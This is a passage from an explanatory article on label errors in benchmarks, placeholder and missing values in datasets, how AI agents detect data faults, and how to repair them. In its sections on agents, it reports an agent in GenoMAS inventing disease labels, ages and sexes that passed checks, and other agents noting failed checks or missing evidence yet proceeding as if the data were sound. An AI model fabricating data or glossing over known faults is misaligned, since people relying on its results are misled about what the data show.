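| ImageNet | Photos, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
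| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average error rate is 3.3%. This is a lower bound because nobody checked the items that the method didn't flag. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items in each set as errors, so a person still has to check these items before changing any labels.

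"Error" has a broad meaning here. Of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet's validation set, 1,428 had a clear alternative label. In 597 cases the workers saw both objects in the photo, in 293 they saw neither, and in 598 they couldn't agree. So about 6% of the images had a questionable label, but the workers could agree on a replacement for only 2.9%. For the film reviews, the workers couldn't agree on 552 of the 725 errors, which may just mean that some reviews are hard to classify as positive or negative.

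Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of the models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But on the mislabeled images alone, larger models' predictions matched the original labels more often than smaller models' did, and the corrected labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues attribute this to systematic errors in the labels, which larger models have the capacity to learn.

The ranking of two models could reverse in a dataset with more label errors. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels if the share of mislabeled images rose by 6% (presumably percentage points). Many companies' own data could easily contain that many errors.

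A few bad questions can change the rankings when all the leading models score close to perfect. Stanford AI Lab reports 88 flawed questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The language model DeepSeek-R1 moved from the third-lowest score to the second-highest after the test was revised.

### The 2026 audit of 168 benchmarks

A task in a current language model benchmark can be wrong in more ways than a labeled photo, because it may include instructions, a software environment and a program that grades the result. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.7, to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent read each task with its reference answer and grading code. It reported a major issue if a competent person with only the instructions couldn't reliably produce an answer that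 the grader would accept.

The agent found major issues in 8,819 tasks, or 25.7%, and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major issues ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment, with medicine at 41.5%.

Wang and colleagues don't count wrong answers separately. They sort the issues into instructions, environment and evaluation, and the evaluation group includes both wrong reference answers and faulty graders. Their percentages do allow an upper limit in some fields:

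- In mathematics, unclear instructions account for 65% of the 490 major issues. At most about 170 can be wrong answers, which is 5.6% of the 3,060 tasks.
- In science, instructions account for 69% of 1,120 major issues, so wrong answers can affect at most about 11% of the 3,233 tasks.
- In safety and alignment, 51% of the issues concern evaluation. Many of these benchmarks use a language model or a detailed scoring guide as the grader, so the wrong answers could be a small part of this.

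Most of the 25.7% are therefore probably not wrong labels in the usual sense. An unclear question can still affect a score the same way, because a good answer counts as a failure.

The figure for safety benchmarks also includes three datasets, out of 22, that don't consist of ordinary questions. PrefCleanBench compares methods for cleaning preference data, BenchmarkCards documents other benchmarks, and BenchRisk deals with the risks of relying on benchmarks. The agent found major issues in 338 of their 343 items, probably because its criteria didn't suit them. Without these three datasets, the rate falls from 42.2% to about 37%.

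Wang and colleagues tested the agent's accuracy by comparing its findings with corrections made independently by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. For this comparison, the agent used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and could also read records of other agents attempting the tasks. It found 14 of the 21 relevant issues the maintainers had fixed (67%), or 17 (81%) counting partial matches. Of its 24 findings on the corrected tasks, 58% matched a fix, or 71% counting partial matches.

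That precision is a lower limit, since the maintainers hadn't fixed everything. When people checked 11 findings on seven tasks that the maintainers hadn't touched, eight were correct and one was partly correct.

People also checked 56 of the major issues behind the main figures and agreed fully with 73% of them, and at least partly with 91%. Those 56 came from 12 well-known benchmarks, none of which tests medicine or safety. The audit found its highest rates in those two areas, so these rates have the least support.

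### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, was meant to be a clean benchmark. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidates. A model has to fix each problem without seeing the tests that check its work.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company would stop reporting scores on it. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

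- In 35.5%, the tests were too strict and rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 138 problems were the ones that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to all the problems in the benchmark. If none of the others were faulty, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%.

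OpenAI also found that the leading models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted. The model had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. Faulty tests like this favor models that have memorized the original solution, so the benchmark's errors raised some scores and lowered others.

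OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too. By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% are broken, those models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, either because the tests accept incomplete work or because the models guessed or remembered what the tests required.

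These closer reviews also give another check on the large audit, whose main figures come from reading the tasks without any record of a model attempting them:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Major issues in the audit | Major or minor issues in the audit | Faulty tasks in the closer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 21 | 57 | At least 82 (OpenAI) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 85 | 227 | 200 by AI agents with a final human judgment, 249 by engineers (OpenAI) |
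| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 5 | 24 | 18 (the maintainers' fixes) |

In all three cases, the audit counted far fewer major issues than the closer review did. The gap is much smaller when minor issues are included, so the agent often noticed a problem but underestimated its severity. The audit's 14.1% rate of major issues for coding benchmarks is therefore probably too low.

An audit of this kind costs about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. That is cheap compared with using six engineers per problem, and the engineers can use the agent's list to decide where to start.

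## How often people and AI agents notice

Nobody can count undiscovered errors. A table with no reported faults may be clean, or people may not have checked it closely, as happened with the heart disease file that several papers describe as having no missing values. Known errors aren't a representative sample of all errors, because people tend to find the easy ones first.

Researchers have two ways around this. One is to plant faults in clean data and count how many a person or program finds. The result applies only to the planted faults, which may be easier or harder to see than natural ones. The other is to have two people check the same data separately. If they find *n*₁ and *n*₂ errors, and *m* errors are on both lists, the total is roughly

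N ≈ *n*₁ · *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose two people check the same data. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first person found two thirds of the second person's errors, so their 20 errors are probably about two thirds of the total, which would be 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. This estimate assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Both people would miss a false 1 January birthday that looks like any other date, so the true total is probably higher.

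### What practitioners report

Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who build AI systems in India, the United States, and East and West Africa for their 2021 paper, *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. They use "data cascade" to mean a chain of harmful effects that starts with a neglected data problem. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two or three years to appear, usually after the system was in use. These figures cover only problems that somebody eventually traced to the data.

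People find many errors when asked to look. *SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026) cites 2017 research in which managers reviewed about 100 recent records from their own departments and marked the obvious mistakes. In that research, 47% of newly created records had at least one critical error. The managers were already working with this data, and a plausible default would not have counted as an obvious mistake.

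Researchers rarely count how often one error appears across a whole field's papers, but they have done so in genetics. Excel turns some gene names into dates, so SEPT2 becomes 2 September. Scientists described the problem in 2004. In 2016, Mark Ziemann and colleagues searched the gene lists published with 3,597 papers and found such errors in 704 of the papers (20%). A 2021 follow-up found them in 31% of 11,117 papers. The second search covered more journals, so the problem may not have grown, but it was still common 17 years after scientists described it. Authors, reviewers and editors had all had the chance to notice the dates.

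### Watching people look

In 2020, Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher gave 33 students a file of invented daily step counts and body mass indexes for 1,786 people. Plotting one column against the other showed a drawing of a gorilla. Five of the 19 students given specific hypotheses to test found the gorilla, compared with 9 of the 14 who were asked only what they could conclude from the data.

The test is small, and a gorilla is an unusual data fault, but the result fits how people work with training data. Someone with a fixed task, such as building a model to predict diabetes, can finish it without plotting the columns.

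### The study that counted missing people as divorced

In March 2015 the sociologists Amelia Karraker and Kenzie Latham published a study of 2,701 marriages in the *Journal of Health and Social Behavior*. Their data came from the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey that interviews people over 50 every two years. They found that a marriage was more likely to end in divorce if the wife became seriously ill, but not if the husband did. The finding received wide press coverage.

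Some people leave a long survey before it ends, and after that nobody knows whether they are still married. The analysis code gave these people the default label "divorced".

In an invented example, 5% of 1,000 healthy wives and 5% of 1,000 seriously ill wives get divorced. If another 10% of the healthy wives and 20% of the ill wives leave the survey, and the code counts them as divorced, it records divorce rates of 15% and 25%. Illness then appears to raise the risk of divorce by two thirds, although it has no effect.

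I-Fen Lin and colleagues at Bowling Green State University found the error after they couldn't reproduce the results. When they asked about the code, Karraker and Latham sent it, and Lin's team saw how it treated people who had left the study. Karraker and Latham then told the journal, which retracted the paper and published a corrected version later in 2015. In the corrected analysis, the link remained only for wives who developed heart problems.

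A 2014 press release about a preliminary version had already put the share of marriages that ended in divorce at 31%, which is high for couples of that age. Comparing that figure with the divorce rate in another source could have exposed the error a year before publication.

The UltraFeedback scoring bug came to light in the same year as the dataset, while the heart-rate code in the pneumonia data went unnoticed for at least 18 years. None of the three faults triggered a warning, and people found them only through extra work: repeating another team's analysis, reading the top-scoring answers or plotting what a model had learned. Faults in data that nobody reuses or plots could go unnoticed indefinitely.

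### AI agents that know faults are possible

An AI agent here means a language model that can run code and look at the results before it answers. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, tested agents on 53 questions about real tables. They planted one kind of fault at a time, in at most 10% of the rows: empty cells, bad values (codes such as -1, 9999 or "TEST"), outliers, inconsistent formats, or contradictions between columns. They told the agents to watch for all five kinds. An agent passed only if its answer exactly matched the one calculated from the correctly repaired table.

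In one of their examples, the task is to find the average fare per mile of some taxi rides. Suppose there are three rides: 5.3 miles for $18.50, 8.2 miles for $25.00, and 7.0 miles with a fare of -1. Leaving out the third ride gives an average of $3.27 per mile. Including it gives $2.13, which is wrong but doesn't look absurd.

With code, the models did well on clean tables and much worse on faulty ones:

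| Model | Clean | Empty cells | Bad values | Outliers | Formats | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 83.3% | 79.2% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9% | 73.6% | 54.7% | 64.6% | 73.6% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 39.6% | 47.2% | 64.6% | 64.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1% | 37.7% | 41.5% | 60.4% | 73.6% | 30.4% |

OpenAI's o4-mini answered all 53 questions correctly when the tables were clean, but only 29 when they contained bad values. These values were obvious errors, either outside the plausible range or of the wrong type. None of the five faults tested was a default value that looks like an ordinary entry.

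A model can notice a fault and still fail the task, for example by deleting a row that contains a -1 when the right repair was to work out the true value from other cells. Across several kinds of fault, o4-mini passed 67.6% of the tasks that required dropping rows but only 44.8% of those that required working out a value. Some runs also passed by applying routine cleaning code without identifying the problem, so a right answer doesn't prove that the model noticed the fault.

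Newer models score much higher on a different test. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 1,000-row tables with planted faults. The models answered 83.8% of the data-quality questions correctly, with scores ranging from 77.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

It would be tempting to read 54.7% and 83.8% as a year's progress, but the tasks are too different:

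| | RADAR | SleuthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Models | From 2025 or earlier | From 2026 |
| Hint | Any of five kinds of fault may be present | Usually the kind of fault, and often the column |
| Task | Repair the table and calculate an exact answer | Name the column, label or rows, or give a verdict |

One question in SleuthBench is which label in a named column "appears to encode missing, unknown, or not-reported values". Someone who can ask that already suspects that the column contains a placeholder. Only two of SleuthBench's eight types of data-quality question concern codes for missing values, and the published scores don't separate them from the rest.

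Every question also has a business version, and some of these reveal less about the fault. For the question about missing values, the business version asks only whether any labels in the column need attention. The models did slightly better on the business versions of the data-quality questions (86.8%) than on the technical ones (80.7%), so the question doesn't always have to name the fault, but someone still has to ask about the column.

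### Noticing when the task is something else

In ordinary work, an analyst asks a question about patients or sales without mentioning any faults in the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, come closest to testing this situation. They took 18 biology questions that an agent should answer from a file of gene activity in individual cells, then edited the files without telling the agents. In one version they removed the evidence for the correct answer, and in another they changed the data to support a different answer.

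After the evidence was deleted, the Claude agents reported in only 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question. In 84% of those runs, they still gave the original answer. In one case, the agent noted that the gene PECAM1, whose data had been deleted, wasn't in the file, but still chose it as "the only option left". Even this test prompted the agents slightly to notice the problem, because the answer form asked whether the data supported the answer. The form also required a choice from a list. Adding an option to say that the data were insufficient more than halved the credit for unsupported answers.

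When the data pointed to a different answer, the agents followed the data in 61% of runs. Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of the reason they didn't do so more often, because the same agents answered 83% of the original questions correctly without any data. On the ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with meaningless codes raised the share of runs that followed the changed data from 58% to 93%. An agent working on a famous table such as the Pima data may likewise rely on what it remembers about diabetes and overlook what is in the file.

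Noticing a problem also doesn't guarantee acting on it. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 tasks about factory quality in which one analysis is valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, an agent might have to confirm that a measuring gauge is reliable before using its readings. The 13 models correctly continued 92% of the time when the check succeeded, but took the right course only 19% of the time when it failed.

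In 272 cases a model correctly reported the result of a failed check, but in 201 of them it still took the wrong course. Some reports left out the invalid results, so the 19% overstates the harm. Experts who read a sample of reports estimated that 47% of the decisions after a failed check led to claims based on invalid evidence (range 31% to 61%). Telling the models that they were allowed to stop raised the top-ranked model's score on failed checks from 23% to 79%, but it also stopped more often when it should have continued.

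*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in failed runs of longer tasks. In 68 of these runs, evidence against the mistaken belief or action appeared before the failure became visible. The agents acted on the evidence in 7 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. Because the study excluded successful runs, it doesn't show how often agents catch such problems overall.

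### Old or empty data without an error code

Agents often get their data from other programs, and a fault there may look like a normal reply. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) compared obvious failures with ones that are easy to miss by changing one reply at a time and keeping everything else the same. Four kinds of failure affected how the tool ran, such as a timeout or a refused request. Four others affected the data: an outdated value, a contradiction, an answer on the wrong topic, and an empty reply.

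| Agent | Tool failures handled (of 40) | Data faults handled (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 39 | 29 |
| Gemini, first setup | 40 | 19 |
| Gemini, second setup | 40 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 |
| Llama | 26 | 13 |

In one test, five agents had to give India's current population. The reply they received contained the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion and included the year, but three of the agents presented that figure as current. The other two gave about 1.43 billion for 2024.

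The empty replies are the closest match to a missing value recorded as "no". To pass, an agent had to report that it had received no data rather than conclude that there was nothing to find. DeepSeek did this in 9 of 10 tests, while Llama and GPT-4.1 mini each did so once. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-fault tests themselves and call the findings a hypothesis. Several of the models were also small or old by 2026.

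Even a more capable model can't notice a fault that its input doesn't reveal. In Besanson's experiment, agents decided how much stock to order using prices that were sometimes out of date, but they couldn't see how old each price was. Outdated prices led to substantially wrong orders in 60% of cases with the cheapest of four models and 62% with the most expensive, and no agent flagged a data problem. A person given only the same price would have missed the problem too. A simple program that could read the date of each price caught every outdated one.

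A model that makes good use of a column is more exposed to the errors in it. In an earlier trial in the same project, an agent that mostly ignored the price made no bad orders because of the false prices, while a better agent that used the price properly made such orders 42% of the time.

### Wrong assumptions about someone else's data

In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) had agents convert recordings of mouse brain activity from eight published studies into a common format. The agents had the data, the papers and the original code. In early tests, they often guessed what a field meant from its name and skipped basic checks, such as comparing the number of trials in the data with the number in the paper. The final instructions therefore required them to inspect the files and compare the sources.

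All 48 runs produced usable files, but only 11 passed every automatic check. Most mistakes were in interpretation, such as deciding which trials to keep or what a variable meant. Two reference solutions gave invalid measurements their own category, while the agents ignored or excluded those trials. In another run, an agent averaged the recordings over such long intervals that much of the brain activity disappeared, yet the model trained on the result scored higher than the one trained on the correct version.

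Newer models and better instructions improved the results. The best combination of model and instructions, which used Claude Opus 5, averaged 91%, though some runs still contained errors.

Two people with expert solutions to compare against rated 1,236 of the agents' decisions. The first rated 159 as wrong or worrying. Taking those 159 as the truth, Zhang and Branson measured how many the second person and several AI reviewers caught:

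| Reviewer | Mistakes caught (of 159) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Second person | 95 | 59 |
| Claude, with the expert solution | 114 | 219 |
| Codex, with the expert solution | 137 | 332 |
| Claude, without it | 45 | 87 |
| Codex, without it | 89 | 234 |

Some AI reviewers worked without an expert solution, as anyone checking a new dataset must. In that setting, Claude missed more than two thirds of the mistakes, and most of Codex's warnings were false.

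The two people agreed on 95 of the 218 decisions that at least one of them flagged. The formula for two independent checkers gives 159 · 154 / 95, or about 258 mistakes, so both people would have missed roughly 40. This estimate is rough because some of the disagreement was about what counts as a mistake.

### Agents that create placeholders

Agents can also add placeholders. Kashireddy, Fariha and Jasim (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization*, planted five faults in 100 emergency-call records and asked four models to find and fix them. One fault was a blank in a column where every other value was 1. All four models found it, but none repaired it correctly when working alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the visible blank with a placeholder, "Unknown". The test is exploratory, with one planted example of each kind of fault.

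A worse case comes from *GenoMAS* (2025), a system in which agents write programs to analyze genetic data. In a study of clogged arteries, an agent couldn't find out which samples came from patients with the disease, so it labeled a random 40% of them as ill. It also made up ages between 40 and 80 and assigned sexes at random. The false labels passed the system's check on their distribution, and the system saved the table as usable. This happened in only two groups of samples, but anyone who received only the finished table would have found no repeated value or odd format to suggest that the data was made up.

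Documentation reduces such guesswork. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), agents wrote programs to calculate figures from European Union data. When the agents had no descriptions of the data's codes, 46 of the 71 programs that ran gave a wrong answer with no error message. With the descriptions, only 23 of 69 did, and the improvement came mostly from agents no longer selecting the wrong categories. Automatic checks can also catch what an agent overlooks. *Schemas That Hold* (2026) describes a system that loads scientific tables and has to account for every value. Its developers planted one error in each of nine copies of the data, and the system set aside, marked or logged all nine errors.

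## What to do with a placeholder once found

The best repair is to replace a placeholder with the true value. If nobody can find that value, an analyst should convert the placeholder to a null, add a missingness indicator, and fill the gap if the model needs a number. Dropping rows or columns loses real data, so the analyst should try these other repairs first. If no repair works, people can limit where they use the model. Any repair can turn out to be wrong, so the analyst should keep the original column in the file.

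### Recovering the true value

Recovering the real value is the only repair that adds information. The value may still exist on a paper form, in a laboratory's own system or in the patient's memory. In *Risk factor screening and predictive modeling of time-in-range in patients with T2DM*, a study of diabetes treatment, the researchers first tried to recover missing values through manual inquiries and imputed only what was still missing, such as 36 heights and 32 weights. They filled each gap five times with different plausible values, which shows how much the results depend on the guesses.

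Recovering the true values relies on the source being right and on staff being able to reach all kinds of people equally well. If staff can ask only patients who come back to the clinic, the remaining gaps will mostly belong to those who got better, moved or died. Comparing the share of values recovered in each group shows whether this has happened.

A program's estimate of the true value is still a guess. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) describe a database of crystal measurements that a language model extracted from published papers. In a simulation, correcting values that seemed to be off by a power of ten brought 92% of them close to the truth, but the other 8% had a different kind of error. The researchers therefore store each correction as a hypothesis and leave the raw value unchanged.

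Language models can also fill in a well-known table from memory. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) tests this by replacing the names in public test tables, and describes repairs, made by eight models, that depended on outside knowledge. Good repairs on a public table are therefore weak evidence that a model can repair a company's private records.

### Converting the code to a null

Converting a placeholder to a missing-value marker is easy, and afterward every program can count the gaps. The conversion assumes that the placeholder always means "missing" in that column, so it has to be done column by column. If someone converts every 0 in the Pima diabetes table, including the real zeros for pregnancies, the lowest number of pregnancies changes from 0 to 1, which is easy to spot.

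Some codes that look like missing values are actual answers. In a well-known table of votes in the US Congress, a question mark stands for various forms of abstention, according to the documentation. A table of hearing tests has "?", "unmeasured" and "absent", and it isn't clear how the three relate. *No Imputation without Representation* (Lenz, Peralta and Cornelis, 2022) lists both tables among those unsuited to research on missing values. When a column has several codes, a second column can store the reason for each null.

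A default inside the normal range is harder to convert because some of the entries are real. In the earlier example, 300 of 10,000 patients were recorded as born on 1 January, and about 27 of those dates were probably real. If the year is reliable, the analyst can keep it and delete the day and month for all 300. This loses about 27 true birthdays but leaves every age correct to within a year.

### Adding a missingness indicator

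Lenz and colleagues ran the broadest test of indicators on real gaps, using 20 datasets in which values were already missing. They trained 13 kinds of classifier on each dataset, filling the gaps in three ways, with and without indicators. They measured AUC with five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times.

With the simplest filling (the mean for numbers, the most common entry for categories), indicators tended to help all 13 classifiers. For seven of them, the improvement was too consistent across datasets to be easily explained by chance (p below 0.05). Lenz and colleagues then reduced the data to 1,148 tables with one incomplete column each, to see how many gaps a column needs before an indicator is more likely to help than hurt:

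| Classifier | p-value for the improvement | Gaps needed in a numeric column |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.003 | No threshold found |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.015 | 130 rows |
| Random forest | 0.038 | No threshold found |
| Logistic regression | 0.079 | Any number |
| Boosted trees, with early stopping | 0.20 | Any number |
| Single decision tree, pruned | 0.23 | 12% of rows |

In every category column where a threshold was found, one or two gaps were enough. This is expected, since the most common entry in such a column is always a real answer too.

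Filling gaps from similar rows or from a regression on the other columns did no better than the simpler method once the indicators were present. Lenz and colleagues call simple filling plus indicators a "safe default". The p-values show how consistent the gains were but not how large.

An indicator assumes that staff will keep skipping values for the same reasons, and old test data can't show when they stop.

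### Filling with the mean

People often fill gaps with the column's mean because this leaves the mean unchanged. But it puts a false spike in the middle of the distribution and reduces the variance. If a share *p* of the values is missing, the variance shrinks to 1 − *p* times that of the real values. In the Pima insulin column, 49% of the values would become the same number, and the standard deviation would fall to 72% of its real size. If the gaps were random, correlations with the other columns would also fall to 72% of their real size.

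The spike does the most harm when patients with missing values differ from those near the mean, as with the P/F ratios, the lung measurements described earlier. In that case, Chen and colleagues recommend a code outside the range of real values, such as -1. Keeping the mean and adding a missingness indicator might not fully solve the problem, because the indicator and the spike mark almost the same patients. Training may divide the effect between them and leave part of the false dip in the risk curve.

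More advanced estimates made the lung data worse in one respect. The unmeasured patients' true values were probably near 1,000, but random-forest and nearest-neighbor methods filled in lower values. Both methods learn from measured patients, and doctors had mostly measured the sick ones. The false values then lowered the predicted risk for patients with poor lungs over a wide range of values. In the urea column, the same methods produced many small spikes, each of which can distort predictions for patients with that value.

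Mean filling is reversible if the mean can't be a real reading, as with 72.405 in the Pima blood pressure column. Every copy of that value can then be changed back to null.

### Filling with the median of each outcome class

Maniruzzaman and colleagues filled the Pima gaps with separate medians for women with and without diabetes, and they did this before cross-validation. For insulin, the two medians are 102.5 and 169.5. Real insulin readings in the table are whole numbers, so only filled rows can have these values:

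| Insulin after filling | Women | With diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| 102.5 | 236 | 0 |
| 169.5 | 138 | 138 |
| A real reading | 394 | 130 |

The filled values reveal the diagnosis. A decision tree can isolate 169.5 with two cut-offs and will correctly classify every woman with that value, including those in the test rows.

The study reports an accuracy of 92.26% in tenfold cross-validation, compared with 74% to 82% in the earlier studies it lists. It attributes the gain to filling gaps with group medians and replacing outliers with medians. But its best result before replacing outliers was already 90.91%. A model that gets all 374 filled rows right needs to be right about only 82% of the other 394 women to reach that score:

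(374 + 0.823 · 394) / 768 = 0.909.

This matches the best of the earlier studies, so the leak could explain the whole improvement up to that point. The calculation assumes that the model used insulin as a feature, which is likely because the column is so informative.

The differences between models also point to a leak, because trees can isolate a single value in the middle of a column and linear models can't. With one set of features, before the outlier step, linear discriminant analysis reached 78% and logistic regression 82%, while a decision tree reached 89% and a random forest 91%.

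Calculating the medians from the training rows alone wouldn't fix this, because the analyst would still need each test patient's diagnosis to choose between the two medians. In a clinic, nobody knows a new patient's diagnosis, so there is no correct value to enter. Entering 102.5 would push the prediction toward "healthy", and entering 169.5 would push it toward "diabetes".

Maniruzzaman and colleagues also report nearly 100% accuracy for the random forest when they trained on all rows but one and tested on the one left out. The leak can't explain that, because 394 women had real insulin readings. Perhaps the program scored the model on rows it had trained on.

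*An Ensemble Approach for the Prediction of Diabetes Mellitus* describes the same kind of filling, with a glucose value of 107 for healthy women and 140 for those with diabetes. *Generalizable Diabetes Risk Stratification via Hybrid Machine Learning Models* (2025) avoids the leak by filling the Pima gaps with medians from a separate training dataset, without using the diagnosis.

An analyst can check a finished table for this fault by listing the most common values in each column and the share of positive outcomes for each value. If one common value has a share of 0% and another has a share of 100%, that is strong evidence of a leak.

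### Filling before the split

Filling gaps before separating the training and test rows also lets information pass between them, but the effect can be tiny if the filling ignores the labels. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, compared correct and leaky versions of five procedures on eight datasets, with three kinds of model and five random splits:

| Procedure that used the test rows | Average change in AUC (percentage points) |
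|---|---|
| Filling gaps with medians from the whole table | -0.11 |
| Standardizing with the whole table's mean and spread | -0.01 |
| Adding copies of a fifth of the test rows to the training rows | +1.52 |
| Choosing features with all the labels | +1.93 |
| Replacing categories with the average label | +2.42 |

The last procedure most resembles class-wise filling because it also puts the label into a feature. In a separate test with logistic regression, the inflation rose to 5.87 points when each category had only about two rows.

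*Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), a study of diabetes risk, calculates its medians from the whole cohort and argues that this is safe because medians don't use the outcome. Sharma's result supports this for median filling when both the gaps and the split are random. Splitting the data first is still better, since it has no downside. Other filling methods can pass more detail between the training and test sets. With nearest-neighbor filling, for example, the estimate for a training row may come from test rows, as *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) explains.

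Some programs that fill in missing values use the labels without making this obvious. One is rfImpute, which finds similar rows by training a random forest to predict the label. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, corrected published results that depended on using it to fill training and test rows together. One fix they suggest, running rfImpute on each set separately, stops information from passing between the sets, but the filled test values would still depend on the test labels. Their other fix, a filling model that learns only from the training rows, is safer, provided it doesn't use the labels to fill the test rows.

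### Dropping rows or columns

Dropping incomplete rows adds no made-up values, and it works well if the gaps are few and random. Berti-Equille (2026) argues in *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models* that the uncertainty of models such as TabPFN is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of rows. Cutting the Pima table from 768 rows to the 392 complete ones would therefore increase uncertainty by about 40%. Dropping the insulin and skin thickness columns instead leaves 724 complete rows.

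It's also easy to miss some rows when deleting those with placeholders. Maniruzzaman and colleagues list an earlier study that deleted the rows with meaningless zeros and kept 460 women. At least 68 of them must still have had a meaningless zero.

If the gaps aren't random, deleting rows changes the mix of patients in the table. Suppose 5% of 800 city patients and 30% of 200 rural patients have a gap. Deleting those rows reduces the rural share from 20% to under 16%, which a comparison of the table before and after deletion will show. Deletion also causes a problem once the model is in use, because a hospital can't drop a patient whose blood pressure is missing.

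Filling a placeholder in the label column with an estimate trains the model on an invented answer. It is better to have someone label the row again or to leave the row out of training.

### Editing the model or restricting its use

A model can sometimes be repaired even when its data can't. The pneumonia model had learned too high a risk for a normal pulse, so Chen and colleagues replaced its risk curve between pulses of 38 and 125 with a flat line at about the level of a recorded 0. For someone with a pulse of 80, this lowers the predicted odds of death by about 23%. They say that replacing each recorded 0 with a random pulse between 38 and 125 and retraining would have had a similar effect.

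The edit takes no retraining, and a doctor can look at the new curve and judge whether it is reasonable. But it has limits:

- It assumes that a 0 meant a normal pulse. Some of the zeros may have had other causes, such as a lost record.
- The flat line gives a pulse of 40 the same risk as one of 80 or 120, because the data contain nothing to tell them apart.
- The old test set can't confirm the edit, since it has no patients in that range either. Only new records with normal pulses can.
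- It can't help where placeholders and real values coincide, as with the lung measurements.

The alternative is to keep the model unchanged and restrict its use to hospitals that still record every normal pulse as 0. The software could enforce this by withholding the prediction when somebody enters a pulse between 38 and 125. Without that check, the restriction depends on every later user reading the documentation.

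### Whether cleaning improves predictions

Cleaning helps a lot in some experiments and hardly at all in others, largely because they test different faults. Berti-Equille removed 15% of the values at random from ten datasets and gave them to TabPFN v2, which marks missing cells itself. Berti-Equille compared several cleaning strategies:

| Strategy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.841 |
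| Mean filling and rescaling to a fixed range | 0.842 |
| Best of 20 cleaning sequences, chosen on separate validation data | 0.843 |
| A standard "full clean" | 0.807 |

The first three results are practically the same. Two small datasets caused most of the loss in the last row. Mean filling can't be the main reason for that loss, since the second strategy used it too. "No cleaning" here means leaving nulls as nulls, so the experiment doesn't support leaving an unmarked -999 in the table.

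The same study shows why a count of filled cells is a poor measure of success. Any filling method gave all ten datasets a perfect completeness score, but the model's accuracy on them ranged from 0.30 to 0.92.

Manoj and colleagues found a much larger benefit in a simulation where 15% of the records had a wrong value in the column the model was learning to predict. Cleaning reduced the average error from 0.175 to 0.136 (in powers of ten), close to the 0.132 of a model trained on perfect data. When the records contained no errors, cleaning raised the error from 0.132 to 0.139 because it removed some genuine values. Giving suspicious records less weight instead of deleting them worked almost as well, with an error of 0.140. The researchers recommend reducing the weight when unusual values may be real.

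The test data need cleaning too, or the evaluation will understate the benefit. Cleaning the training data cut the error by 22% when measured against the true values, but the reduction appeared to be only 16% when measured against uncleaned test records.

Cleaning only the training table can also make predictions worse. Budach and colleagues added placeholder codes to the training rows, the test rows or both. Models did worst when only the test rows had the codes, and some classifiers became less accurate than always guessing the most common class. A developer creates this same situation by repairing the training table while the live system keeps sending -999. When both sets had the codes, the damage was usually smaller.

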